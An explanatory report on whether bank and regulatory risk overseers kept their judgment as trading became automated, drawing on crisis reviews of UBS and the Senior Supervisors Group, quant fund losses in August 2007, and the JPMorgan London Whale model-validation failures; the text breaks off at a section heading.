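# Whether financial risk overseers kept their judgment after trading was automated

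## Who oversees automated trading and what keeping their judgment would mean

In algorithmic trading, a computer program sets the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human intervention. This is now a common way to trade shares, futures and currencies. Banks and trading firms employ risk managers, compliance officers and model validators to check these programs and the mathematical models behind them, and governments employ regulators to check the firms. Model validators test whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. These overseers mostly check things that other people built, and the programs act faster than any person can follow.

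Their work exists because of model risk, the potential for loss or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. The loss can be sudden. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, describe how Knight Capital, a major American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, after dormant code became active and sent millions of erroneous orders. A competitor soon bought the firm.

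### From floors and telephones to algorithms

For most of the twentieth century people traded by talking. Futures traders shouted in pits, share traders met on exchange floors, and American dealers who traded shares outside the exchanges used the telephone. *Insurgent capitalism* (MacKenzie and Pardo-Guerra, 2014) describes the telephone business as a flow of paper slips that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, found hard to police. In 1963 the SEC proposed using computers to solve this problem, so an early official argument for automating this market was that it would make oversight easier. The dealers' association put its members' price quotations on an electronic system, NASDAQ, in 1971. The London Stock Exchange began screen trading on 27 October 1986, and the magazine Financial History (2011) printed photographs of its floor from that day and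 the day before.

When trading moved to screens, there was still a person at each end of the trade. According to MacKenzie's book *Trading at the Speed of Light*, exchanges' systems in the 1980s and 1990s were usually designed for human users, which made it awkward to connect a program to them. Island, a venue that opened in New York in 1995, was the first to cater fully and deliberately for automatic trading. It could match a buyer with a seller in a couple of milliseconds, about a thousand times faster than its closest electronic rival. MacKenzie and Pardo-Guerra write that by around 2008, a share-trading venue in North America, Western Europe or East Asia could hardly do without the features Island had introduced.

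The New York Stock Exchange was the last to automate, and its floor traders handled its listed stocks mainly by hand until October 2006. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) reports that between January 2005 and October 2009, the exchange's average time to execute a small order fell from 10.1 seconds to 0.7, and its share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79.1 percent to 25.1 percent as business moved to other venues. It also reports that trades in those stocks rose from 2.9 million a day in 2005 to 22.1 million in 2009, while the average trade shrank from 724 shares to 268. Anyone checking trades one at a time therefore had more than seven times as many to check, and the trades were smaller and spread across more venues.

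Futures trading also became largely electronic. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, reported in its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013) that electronic platforms carried about 91.5 percent of US exchange volume by 2012. Electronic trading isn't always algorithmic, since people can also enter orders by hand. Haynes and Roberts (2019), in *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, separated automated from manual trading. In the two years to October 2018, programs accounted for 84.4 percent of volume in currency futures, 73.7 percent in equity futures and 55.5 percent in agricultural futures, so manual trading had shrunk considerably but continued in all three.

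Traders once chose their own orders based on a valuation or a client's request. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Algorithmic Trading Briefing Note* (2015), the work of financial supervisors from ten countries and the European Union, describes traders who instead adjust an algorithm within certain limits, such as by making it trade more or less aggressively, while the algorithm generates the orders. According to the CFTC, manual controls moved "upstream" to the design of systems and "downstream" to their management.

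That changed the questions an overseer has to ask. A supervisor on a trading floor could ask a trader why he had just bought. With an algorithm, the overseer has to ask about a rule that somebody wrote months earlier, and how it behaves in a market its author may not have foreseen.

### Who checks whom

Banks divide responsibility for risk among three lines of defence. In the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's international guidelines, *Corporate governance* (2026), the first line is the business itself, which owns the risk it takes. The second line is risk management and compliance, which measure and monitor that risk independently of the business. The third is internal audit, which assures the board that the arrangement works. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) reissued its own version of the three lines in July 2026. The IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026) call for safeguards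 when a chief auditor takes on second-line duties, since auditors would otherwise be checking their own work.

On an ordinary day, the head of an algorithmic trading desk might make a program less aggressive before an interest-rate announcement, and answer for the result. A risk manager in the second line sees that the desk's exposure passed its limit at eleven o'clock and calls to ask why. A compliance officer works through a queue of alerts, looking for spoofing, the illegal practice of placing orders only to cancel them. An internal auditor picks twenty code changes from the last quarter and looks for the test results and sign-off for each.

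Outside the firm, bank supervisors such as the Federal Reserve oversee the soundness of banks. An examiner might spend the day reading a bank's validation reports and asking what the bank did about each objection. Market regulators such as the SEC and the CFTC oversee conduct and the market itself, and an analyst there might reconstruct the orders around a sudden jump in price. Exchanges also police their own members.

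The three lines are a scheme for banks, though, and plenty of algorithmic trading happens outside banks. Tyler Capital, the London firm where Min and Borch did their fieldwork, has about fifty staff and trades only its own money. At small firms like this, the owners, whose capital is at stake, often do much of the oversight themselves.

### Three kinds of model

A bank uses several kinds of model, and the three that matter here go wrong in different ways.

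A valuation model prices something that has no ready market price, such as a long-dated option that a bank wrote for a single client. If the model is wrong, the firm's accounts are wrong too, possibly for months before anyone loses cash.

A risk model estimates how much a portfolio could lose. The best known measure is value at risk, or VaR: the loss a portfolio should not exceed over a set period with a stated probability, such as 95 percent. To see how it works, take today's portfolio and calculate what it would have gained or lost on each of the last 100 trading days. Suppose the six worst results are losses of $9 million, $6 million, $4 million, $3 million, $2.5 million and $2 million. On 95 of the 100 days the portfolio did no worse than lose $2 million, so its one-day 95 percent VaR is $2 million. (Banks use longer histories than this. Some assume that returns follow a normal distribution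 and multiply the standard deviation by 1.645.)

VaR marks where the worst 5 percent of days begin, not how bad they get, so the worst day in the example could have cost $90 million instead of $9 million without changing the VaR. A calm hundred days would also produce a low VaR, even if large losses followed. An overseer can partly check the model by counting the days when losses exceed the VaR. With a 95 percent VaR, that should happen on about one day in twenty, or 12 to 13 times in a year of 250 trading days. If it happens thirty times, the model is almost certainly understating the risk.

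Trading algorithms produce orders. Some split a large order into small pieces to limit its effect on the price, and others quote prices continuously or exploit price differences between venues. An order-splitting algorithm was running during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when major US share indices fell more than 5 percent in minutes and recovered almost as quickly. It was set to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. It based its pace on recent trading volume and, according to the CFTC, took no account of price or time, so it kept selling as the price collapsed. An accurate VaR figure for the seller's portfolio would not have revealed that flaw.

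An overseer may have weeks to find a valuation error and a few months of data to catch a bad VaR model, but only seconds or minutes to stop a runaway algorithm. The skills also differ, since a validator who can analyze an option-pricing formula may know little about how an order program behaves when market data arrive late. Evidence about one kind of model can therefore be applied to another only with caution. This matters especially for evidence from the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when the problems were mostly with valuation and risk models.

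### Knowledge, time, standing and practice

A testable meaning of "kept their judgment" is that an overseer given a faulty model or algorithm would find the fault and get it fixed before it does harm. That takes enough knowledge to find the fault, time to act, the standing to be heeded, and recent practice. Bank regulators use a similar idea called effective challenge, which means critical analysis by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

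Regulators have asked for most of this in various documents. The CFTC wanted supervision staff to have the authority and knowledge to intervene, and noted that the people running an algorithm must decide quickly while taking in a lot of information. On standing, the Senior Supervisors Group held that risk managers should be able to delay or decline an activity until senior management has considered it. The BIS's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks* recommends that the board or its risk committee approve the dismissal of a chief risk officer, which makes it harder to remove one who raises unwelcome objections. On practice, the Senior Supervisors Group advised firms to test their procedures for trading incidents regularly. Regulators need knowledge as well. In *Statement of Concurrence Regarding Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards*, O'Malia (2013), then a CFTC commissioner,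 wrote that the agency could oversee automated markets effectively only if it had a strong understanding of them.

Each shortage leaves its own traces and needs its own remedy.

| What was missing | What an investigator would find | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | The overseer had the documents and the hours to read them, and passed the fault anyway | Training, different hires, simpler models |
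| Time | The overseer recognised the fault after the orders had gone out | Automatic limits, gradual launches, more staff |
| Standing | A written objection, and a business that went ahead regardless | Power to refuse, direct access to the board |
| Practice | Someone who used to do the task well now does it slowly or wrongly | Drills, regular spells of manual work |

Real cases are harder to classify. The CFTC noted that, according to some reports, about 40 minutes passed between the start of Knight Capital's malfunction and human intervention. That delay alone is consistent with almost any row of the table. The staff may not have understood what they were seeing, may have lacked permission to stop it, or may never have rehearsed doing so. Emails, access rights and training records could help distinguish between these explanations. The shortages also worsen one another, since a risk manager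 whose objections are ignored has little reason to keep studying the models.

The fastest algorithms respond to the market in millionths or even billionths of a second, which in Min and Borch's view leaves little room for human intervention. Even with better training, nobody could step in between two such orders. People can still set limits before trading starts and halt it once something looks wrong, so it is reasonable to ask whether they had enough time for those two jobs.

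Saying that overseers "kept" their judgment assumes they once had it. Deskilling means losing an ability because automation removed the practice that sustained it, which differs from never having learned it. An error that an overseer misses today looks much the same in either case.

### What evidence there is

The best evidence would come from testing the same overseers before and after their market automated, using planted faults of equal difficulty, and comparing them with overseers whose market did not change in those years. Without the comparison group, new products and rules could account for any difference. The New York Stock Exchange's automation in October 2006 offered a fair opportunity for such a study, because the date was known and NASDAQ's stocks, which had already traded in a highly automated way for several years, could have provided the comparison. Nobody seems to have done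 the study.

Reviews after failures are the richest substitute because investigators can obtain internal documents and question the people involved. But investigators already know the outcome, so a memo that contained the warning looks far more obvious to them than it did among hundreds of others at the time. These reviews also cover only failures. Suppose overseers across the industry face 1,000 serious errors in a year and stop 950 of them. The remaining 50 cause losses, some of those losses lead to inquiries, and every inquiry finds an overseer who missed something. If the overseers had stopped only 500, each inquiry would read much the same. Such reviews can therefore show how oversight fails, but they are close to useless for estimating how often it does. The Senior Supervisors Group urged firms to log near-misses even when no money was lost. Such logs would help show how often oversight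 succeeds, but firms seldom publish them.

Enforcement orders have the same selection problem and are narrower. In 2011 the New York Mercantile Exchange fined Infinium Capital Management $350,000 for failing to adequately supervise, test and control a trading system that it had launched after limited testing. An authority can win a case like that by showing that a control was missing, without finding out whether the compliance officer understood the algorithm. Many orders are also settlements whose wording the two sides negotiated.

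Supervisory surveys are very useful because they include firms that have not failed. But supervisors rely heavily on policy documents and on what staff tell them, and staff may adjust their answers because they know a supervisor is asking. A firm can have an excellent written procedure for challenging models even if nobody there is able to carry it out.

Interviews and fieldwork come closer to what people actually do, but they depend on firms granting access. Min and Borch draw on 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020, three visits to Tyler Capital of a couple of days each, and the firm's incident reports. Tyler Capital let them in and waived its anonymity, and they suggest this may be because its managers hoped to set a standard for the industry. They judge that the firm had probably gone further than most in building reliable practices, though it still had incidents.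 Firms with weaker controls have less reason to let researchers in.

Failure reviews and enforcement orders make oversight look worse than it is, while surveys and fieldwork probably make it look better. A weakness that appears in both kinds of source deserves more weight than one reported only after a disaster.

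## What reviews of the 2007–2009 crisis found about risk managers' judgment

From 2007 to 2009, large banks lost hundreds of billions of dollars, much of it on mortgage-linked securities whose risk their models had understated. Supervisors, a US commission and some of the banks then investigated why risk managers had not objected. They reported how well overseers challenged models while algorithmic trading was still spreading.

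But these were mainly valuation and risk models, and people traded the mortgage securities by negotiation. The reviews alone therefore cannot show how algorithmic trading affected anyone's judgment. Automated trading did play a part in one episode of the crisis, in August 2007, when funds that picked shares by computer lost heavily within a few days.

### The security that the models misjudged

The largest losses came from collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A bank makes a CDO from bonds backed by pools of mortgages. Each pool's bonds are ranked, and the lowest absorb the pool's first losses. The bank collects low-ranking bonds from many pools and divides the collection into slices ranked in the same way. The top slice, called super-senior, loses money only after everything beneath it has been wiped out. Rating agencies gave it AAA, their highest grade.

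Suppose a CDO holds one bond from each of 100 mortgage pools, and each bond absorbs its pool's losses between 5 and 8 percent. If ten pools lose 8 percent and the rest lose less than 5, ten bonds become worthless and the CDO's lower slices absorb the losses. If all the pools lose 5 percent, no bond loses anything. But if they all lose 8 percent, every bond is worthless, and so is the super-senior slice. That slice is therefore very safe when only some pools do badly, but very exposed to a nationwide housing slump.

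Unlike a CDO, an AAA company bond usually gets into trouble because of something at that company. But CDOs had little price history of their own, so some banks used the calm price history of AAA company bonds in their risk models instead. An overseer could have caught this without rebuilding the model, by asking which prices had gone into it and why anyone expected a CDO to behave like a company's debt.

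### Why some firms did better

The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) is the most useful comparison because it covered firms that had avoided large losses as well as firms that had not. The group, which then consisted of seven agencies from five countries, sent a questionnaire to eleven large banks and securities firms, met their senior managers in November 2007, and discussed its observations with the industry in February 2008.

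| Task | Firms that avoided large unexpected losses | Firms that did worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valuing CDOs | Had their own staff analyze the underlying loans | Leaned on ratings and kept super-senior slices at or near face value |
| Measuring risk | Compared several measures, sometimes including plain totals of what they held | Tended to accept the estimate of their main risk system |
| Changing assumptions | Could alter them quickly as markets changed | Kept outdated assumptions that managers did not probe |
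| Warning senior managers | In some cases began in the summer of 2006 | In some cases waited until 2007 |

Only a few firms had their own valuation models for these super-senior slices before the third quarter of 2007, and those firms generally avoided large surprises. Some of the better firms also tested doubtful valuations by making the trading desk sell part of the holding to see what price it got. The supervisors were struck that firms which relied on rating agencies for CDOs already had more sophisticated ways of judging credit in their other businesses. Those firms probably already employed people who could have asked the right questions.

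In the third quarter of 2007, firms reported between two and sixteen days on which their losses exceeded VaR. About three would be normal for a 95 percent VaR, and fewer than one for a 99 percent VaR. Any overseer could have seen from sixteen such days that the model was wrong, but by then the losses had already occurred. When firms recalculated VaR with newer market data, most of the figures rose by 30 to 80 percent.

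Stress tests, which estimate the loss in an imagined bad event, should have covered what VaR leaves out. But several firms that lost money had based both on the same historical data, so they learned nothing new from the stress tests. Risk managers who wanted harsher scenarios lacked the standing to persuade business heads and senior managers. Some said that the larger the shock they proposed, the less plausible those managers found it.

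No firm cited a lack of independence among its risk managers as a problem, but at the firms that did worse, risk managers had less contact with the people running the business. A separate reporting line seems to do little good if nobody on the trading side talks to the risk managers.

Time was less of a constraint, since firms that spotted the danger in mid-2006 had up to a year to sell, or to hedge by buying offsetting protection. Doing so became too expensive in the second quarter of 2007, so a firm that waited until then could understand its position well and still be unable to reduce its risk cheaply.

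This comparison calls for caution because the managers already knew their results when they described their practices, and a manager whose firm had done well would naturally remember its discussions as searching. Eleven firms are too few to show which of the dozens of practices mattered, and some firms may have done well simply because they disliked the CDO business. The supervisors wrote only that the practices "may be associated" with performance, and they finished their work before the worst months of the crisis. They did not name the firms, so readers can't check how the better ones fared in 2008. The finding about valuation models deserves the most weight, because it is easier to establish whether a firm had such a model before the losses than whether its managers had a "robust dialogue".

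The Senior Supervisors Group returned to the subject in *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), for which firms graded their own practices against published recommendations. Investment Executive reported that the group concluded that governance, incentives, information technology and internal controls still needed substantial work.

### Fifty billion dollars that hardly appeared in the reports

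UBS, a Swiss bank, had many of these weaknesses at once. In April 2008 it published a shareholder report on its write-downs (reductions in the stated value of its assets). The report summarized a 400-page investigation by 20 UBS lawyers, according to the magazine CFO. The write-downs on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) came to $18.7 billion in 2007, and UBS reported another $19 billion for the first quarter of 2008, according to Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. One desk, with 35 to 40 people at its peak, accounted for around $12 billion of the 2007 figure. It assembled CDOs for sale and kept super-senior slices as a source of steady profit.

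UBS's regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, required the investigation and then did its own. *Subprime Crisis* (2008) put the bank's write-downs up to mid-2008 at about $42.8 billion. Super-senior CDOs, of which UBS had held $50 billion just before the crisis, accounted for $21.7 billion of that.

These holdings hardly appeared in the reports that risk managers and executives read. UBS had hedged many of them and reported only its net position. One type of hedge covered losses only up to 2 to 4 percent of a position's value, but the bank still left the whole position out of the totals it gave to senior management. If the desk held $1 billion of CDOs with protection on the first 3 percent, the net figure would be zero. If those CDOs lost 30 percent of their value, the protection would pay $30 million and UBS would lose $270 million.

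A plain total of what the bank owned would have revealed the problem, and so would a ceiling on that total, but most of the business lines had no such ceiling. Risk control also did not properly question several assumptions behind the reports:

- It gave too much weight to the AAA rating, and UBS's data systems held little information about the underlying mortgages, such as the year in which lenders had made them.
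- It shared the traders' belief that UBS could sell its AAA mortgage-linked securities within a month at an acceptable price.
- It used VaR and stress tests based on five fairly good years. UBS had considered harsher settings and discarded them as unrealistic.

UBS acknowledged that its market risk control team had failed to "challenge" the CDO desk enough, AFP reported in *UBS explains huge subprime losses* (2008).

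Risk controllers mainly lacked knowledge of the danger. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that those at UBS had recognised it and deliberately ignored it. Others at the bank did know about parts of the problem. Its research analysts gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", although even they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. Internal auditors told a risk committee that the slices protecting a super-senior CDO could erode suddenly. The committee asked for an in-depth analysis of the investment bank's positions, but received the results after the crisis had begun.

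Risk controllers were also short of time and standing. Traders pressed for quick decisions, which the regulator thought encouraged controllers to check as quickly and as little as possible. UBS approved CDOs one transaction at a time, at a late stage, and began approving some hedges only after it already held the CDOs, when an objection would have come too late to stop the bank from acquiring them. In early 2007 the bank's treasury proposed a cap on the investment bank's illiquid assets, but the cap was not adopted.

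Senior managers raised the decline in US housing in September 2006, and investment bankers assured them that all was well. The managers could have ordered a count of the holdings, but they accepted this verbal assurance for almost a year. The chairman and chief executive received their first full account of the exposure on 6 August 2007. This makes it hard to blame the outcome on models alone.

The regulator was too generous to the overseers when it wrote that no one could have foreseen the practical implications of the crisis or its speed. It also reported that some competitors had started to reduce their exposure to US housing in the third quarter of 2006. An overseer at UBS could have asked for a limit without predicting the month of the crash.

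The regulator also had a stake in the findings, because it had supervised UBS throughout, though it conceded that supervisory authorities had failed to recognise the risks in time. According to the account in CFO, the bank's investigation found no evidence that regulators had criticised how UBS managed its risks.

### Supervisors who relied on the same numbers

Under international rules, a bank could use its VaR model to work out how much capital it needed against trading losses, so a model that understated risk also reduced the bank's safety margin. Supervisors therefore had a strong reason to challenge the models, but the main British and American reviews found that they had done too little.

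*The Turner Review* (2009), by Adair Turner, chair of the UK's Financial Services Authority, criticised VaR models for using short histories and for assuming that past patterns would continue. Many models also assumed that price changes follow a normal distribution, under which a daily loss of five standard deviations should occur about once in 14,000 years of trading. During the crisis, prices repeatedly moved by amounts that were nearly impossible according to models.

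Turner also argued that the complexity of the techniques had made it harder for boards to exercise judgment and had falsely reassured them when simple signs, such as rapid growth in lending, pointed to danger. UBS fits this description, since its balance sheet grew quickly for years without a hard limit.

RiskMetrics Group (2009), which had a commercial interest because it sold risk models, replied that some of the regulator's reasons for rejecting VaR were wrong, though it offered some good reasons of its own. But the better firms in the supervisors' comparison also used VaR, alongside other measures, so the case against relying on VaR alone is much stronger than the case against using it.

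Turner was equally critical of his own agency. He said its supervisors had concentrated on individual firms and paid too little attention to the system as a whole. They had also assumed that markets would mostly correct themselves and that a firm's senior managers were better placed than regulators to judge its risks. A regulator who believes this has little reason to learn the firm's models well enough to challenge them. Turner had become chairman only in September 2008, so he was mostly judging other people's decisions.

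The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, similarly found in *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) that banks and rating agencies had too often let mathematical models replace judgment. Charles Prince, the former chief executive of Citigroup, told the commission that it would not have been useful to hear of a one-in-a-billion chance of trouble with $40 billion of AAA securities. He would have been right if the estimate had been accurate, but it was badly wrong, and he needed someone to tell him so.

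The commission blamed supervisors for failing to use powers they already had. It said that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could have restrained Citigroup, and that the SEC could have required more capital at the big investment banks. The finding does not show how many supervisors understood the danger. Six of the ten commissioners endorsed the report and four dissented. In the year the report was published, US bank regulators made effective challenge part of their formal guidance on models.

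### Risk managers who trusted models and risk managers who did not

Risk managers could use a model without believing its results. In *From counting risk to making risk count* (2011), the management scholar Anette Mikes studied how banks' risk managers used their numbers. The paper draws on two detailed case studies and 53 interviews at five other major banks between 2001 and 2010.

Mikes found "quantitative enthusiasm" in some banks, where risk managers were committed to measurement and tried to model more kinds of risk. In others she found "quantitative scepticism". Risk managers there saw the figures as limited, relied more on experience, and gave senior managers scenarios and their own opinions about emerging risks. Both approaches existed in the industry at the same time, so the spread of models cannot fully explain why some overseers stopped questioning them.

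Mikes did not, however, test both groups on the same faulty model to see how many people caught the fault. Scepticism alone would not guarantee success, because a risk manager who distrusts every model may have no particular reason to object to the one that is about to fail. The useful objection at UBS was the specific one that the hedge covered only the first few percent of losses. To raise it, someone had to doubt the summary and also read the terms of the hedge.

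### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that used computers to select shares suffered sudden losses. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, both at MIT, investigated the losses in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* They did not have the funds' trading records, so they simulated a simple strategy similar to the ones the funds used.

Each day the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better, which means borrowing shares and selling them to profit if they can be bought back for less. With N shares, the weight on each is −(r − m)/N, where r is that share's return the day before and m is the average return of all N. If three shares returned 3, 0 and −3 percent, the strategy sells the first short, takes no position in the second and buys the third. Its purchases and short sales are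 equal in value, so a general rise or fall in the market should not affect it much.

The simulated strategy lost 1.16 percent on 7 August, 2.83 percent on 8 August and 2.86 percent on 9 August, then gained 5.92 percent on 10 August. Funds magnified such returns with borrowed money. A fund with $4 of purchases and $4 of short sales for each dollar of capital would have lost about 25 percent of its capital in the first three days. If it had continued through the fourth day, it would have ended down about 7 percent.

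Khandani and Lo proposed that one or more large funds had closed their positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. A fund that does this sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it has sold short. That moves prices against every other fund with similar positions, and some of those funds then cut their own, which moves prices further. They called this a hypothesis because their evidence was indirect, but the rapid rebound fits it well. Prices would have been less likely to recover if the strategy had misvalued the shares.

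A risk manager at one of these funds could know the fund's own model thoroughly and still miss the danger posed by what other funds held. One clue was that the simulated strategy's average daily return had fallen from 1.38 percent in 1995 to 0.13 percent in 2007, which suggested that many competitors were pursuing the same profits. A fund that borrowed more to make up for the decline also became more vulnerable if many funds sold at once.

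The overseers had days to act, but acting quickly was not necessarily right. Closing the positions on the evening of 9 August would have locked in the 25 percent loss and missed the recovery, while waiting would have risked the fund's survival if the selling had continued. Losses of this kind were so unusual that few risk managers could have had much practice at this decision. The episode therefore shows a limit on what overseers inside a single firm could know, and offers little evidence that automation had weakened their skill.

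### Whether there was sound judgment to lose

Some overseers had sound judgment in 2007. A minority of firms had valued CDOs themselves and acted in time. The Senior Supervisors Group observed that top managers at some of the firms that did well had experience in capital markets, and that this helped them respond when prices became uncertain. If such people retired and their successors had only ever watched automated systems, the industry could lose that judgment.

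Experience could also mislead. After losing heavily on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, UBS concluded that it should prefer securities it could easily sell over loans it could not. This made mortgage-linked securities look attractive, but the bank then found that it couldn't sell them.

There is stronger evidence against the idea that oversight was generally good in an earlier period. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, virtually all other market players had made the same errors as UBS, and supervisors had missed the danger too. Oversight was also unreliable when people traded face to face. Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, who traded futures in Singapore, lost £827 million. Leeson also ran the office that recorded his trades, and his superiors failed to end that arrangement, although the flaw in it was visible without a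 model.

In most of the 2007 failures, overseers seem never to have acquired the knowledge they needed, or their firms had it and did not use it. CDOs backed by subprime mortgages were new, so few risk managers could have learned to judge them well and then lost the skill. The baseline is therefore good judgment at some firms and poor judgment at many. Anyone who claims that automation later eroded that judgment would need to identify firms or skills that were good to begin with and show that they got worse.

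## Challenging a model before and after it is approved

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance that made effective challenge a formal expectation. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. Nine months later, traders at JPMorgan Chase began a series of trades that cost the bank about $6.2 billion, while a newly approved risk model estimated the risk at roughly half the old model's figure.

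SR 11-7 lasted fifteen years, until 17 April 2026, when the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Both documents describe much the same validation work, most of which went wrong at JPMorgan.

### What a validator looks at

Validation starts with an inventory, the bank's list of models in use or under development. An annual email asking each department what models it has produces a superficial inventory. To find the models actually in use, a validator starts with an important figure, such as the VaR in the chief executive's daily report, and traces it back through every calculation that feeds it. This turns up spreadsheets that nobody thought of as models, as well as models that share an assumption. Approving four models separately gives little more assurance than approving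 one if all four rely on prices from the same calm period.

The definition of a model determines what goes on the list. SR 26-2 excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A program that sells a fixed share of recent trading volume might therefore not count as a model, and a bank would need some other process to catch its flaws.

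The validator next checks conceptual soundness, which is whether the design, assumptions and data suit the model's purpose. This check can easily become a formality in which the validator confirms that the developer's long document has sections on assumptions and limitations, and both of them sign. A serious validator picks the assumption that would do the most damage if it were false, looks for evidence against it, and changes it to see how far the result moves. For the CDO models of 2007, that was the assumption that the price history of company bonds could stand in for that of CDOs. For models whose theory is hard to assess, the Federal Reserve suggests comparing them with other models or using interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input contributes to the output.

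Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. For VaR this is back-testing, which counts the days when losses exceeded the VaR figure. Longer tests are much better at detecting bad models. Suppose a validator passes a 95 percent VaR model if losses exceed its figure on no more than 6 percent of the days tested. If days are independent, a bad model whose true rate is 10 percent has about a 25 percent chance of passing a 50-day test (three or fewer breaches), but only about a 2 percent chance of passing a 250-day test (fifteen or fewer). A validator who accepts a short test because data are scarce will therefore pass many bad models. A bank-wide count can also look acceptable while one desk's model fails, because gains elsewhere offset that desk's losses.

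A model still needs monitoring after it is approved. Weak monitoring usually takes the form of a monthly report in which every indicator stays green because nobody has revisited the thresholds. The validator should check whether the products, the clients or the market have changed since approval. If a portfolio has tripled, last year's good back-test does not show that the model works for the current portfolio.

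Models bought from a vendor are harder to challenge because the seller may refuse to show the code or the data. A validator can still test the product on inputs with known answers and compare its estimates with the bank's own outcomes, though some banks might just file the vendor's test report. The Federal Reserve also expects banks to justify any adjustments they make to a vendor's model, which is sensible because the vendor never tested those changes.

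Validation normally comes before first use. SR 26-2 allows exceptions for an urgent business need, with closer monitoring or limits on use until the model is validated. But the people who want the model are usually the ones who describe how urgent the need is.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London branch also ran the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a collection of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The portfolio was supposed to offset some of the bank's lending risk. Its positions grew so large that other traders called Bruno Iksil, who traded for the portfolio, the London Whale. People made these trades, sometimes hundreds in a day, so the case is about challenging a risk model and has little to do with the speed of algorithms.

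The main public account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a bipartisan staff report of about 300 pages. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, added later findings in a letter to bank regulators, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2012). (Levin sent it in 2013, and the printed year is a mistake.)

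In the summer of 2011 Javier Martin-Artajo, a senior manager in the London office, asked its chief quantitative analyst, Patrick Hagan, for new VaR models that would produce lower results. That December the bank told the office to cut its risk-weighted assets, which regulators use to set how much capital a bank must hold. Martin-Artajo proposed to get about $7 billion of the reduction by changing models and only $2 billion by changing what the office owned.

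In January 2012 the office's VaR exceeded its own limit and, for four days in a row, pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit. Senior executives temporarily raised the bank-wide limit to $140 million, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) also described an increase made in anticipation of the new model. On 20 January a risk manager told the bank's chief risk officer that the new model would cut the VaR of the relevant holdings by 44 percent.

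The bank's Model Review Group, its second-line validators, approved the new model at the end of January, although questions remained about how it worked and how the office would run it. Under the new model, the office's VaR fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach even though the office's holdings had not changed comparably. By the end of March the portfolio had tripled, from about $51 billion to $157 billion in notional value, the face amount on which the contracts' payments depend. Under the old model, the larger portfolio would have breached both limits.

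An overnight halving should have prompted an investigation. A validator could have asked how much of the drop came from each change of method, how much came from new data, and how much remained unexplained. JPMorgan's management task force reported in January 2013 that the Model Review Group had required only limited back-testing and had not examined the results closely enough. It also found some evidence that the group had hurried because the office was pressing for approval.

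#### The spreadsheet error

The new model ran on spreadsheets, into which staff entered trading data by hand. The task force reported a mistake in one of them. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet subtracted the old rate from the new one and divided the result by the sum of the two rates. The modeller had meant to divide by their average.

If a rate rises from 2.00 to 2.10 percent, the change is 0.10 and the average of the two rates is 2.05, so the correct relative change is 0.10 ÷ 2.05, or 4.88 percent. Dividing by the sum of the rates instead gives 0.10 ÷ 4.10, or 2.44 percent. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, this mistake halves every relative change, and so halves the volatility (the standard deviation of the changes).

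In the simplest kind of VaR, an error in the volatility estimate causes a proportional error in the VaR. For a $1 billion position with a daily volatility of 4 percent, the 95 percent VaR is 1.645 × 0.04 × $1 billion, or $65.8 million. If a mistake halves the volatility estimate to 2 percent, the VaR also halves, to $32.9 million.

The public figures don't show that this error caused the whole fall in VaR from $132 million to $66 million, even though both involve a factor of two. The task force wrote only that the error had probably halved a volatility input and lowered the VaR. The model also had other faults and used a new method. The effects of these changes multiply. If a correct version of the new method would have cut VaR by 20 percent, and the error had then halved the result, the total fall would have been 60 percent. The actual fall was 50 percent, so in that case the error must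 have affected only part of the calculation.

The 2011 figures give another reason to keep the two apart. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* noted that JPMorgan reported the office's VaR for the first quarter of 2011 as $60 million under both methods. For the first quarter of 2012, the new method gave $67 million and the old one $129 million. If one error had halved every result, the 2011 figures should have differed by a similar factor, unless the bank calculated them differently. Nobody seems to have published a proper breakdown, and the 44 percent forecast does not help, because Hagan's early version may already have contained the mistake.

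A validator could easily have found the error by typing in two rates and checking the answer with a calculator. But this required testing the spreadsheet that the office would actually use, because reading the description of the method would not have revealed the mistake. The OCC later found that the Model Review Group was not fully aware of how the bank implemented or used its VaR models.

#### A reasonable argument for the new model

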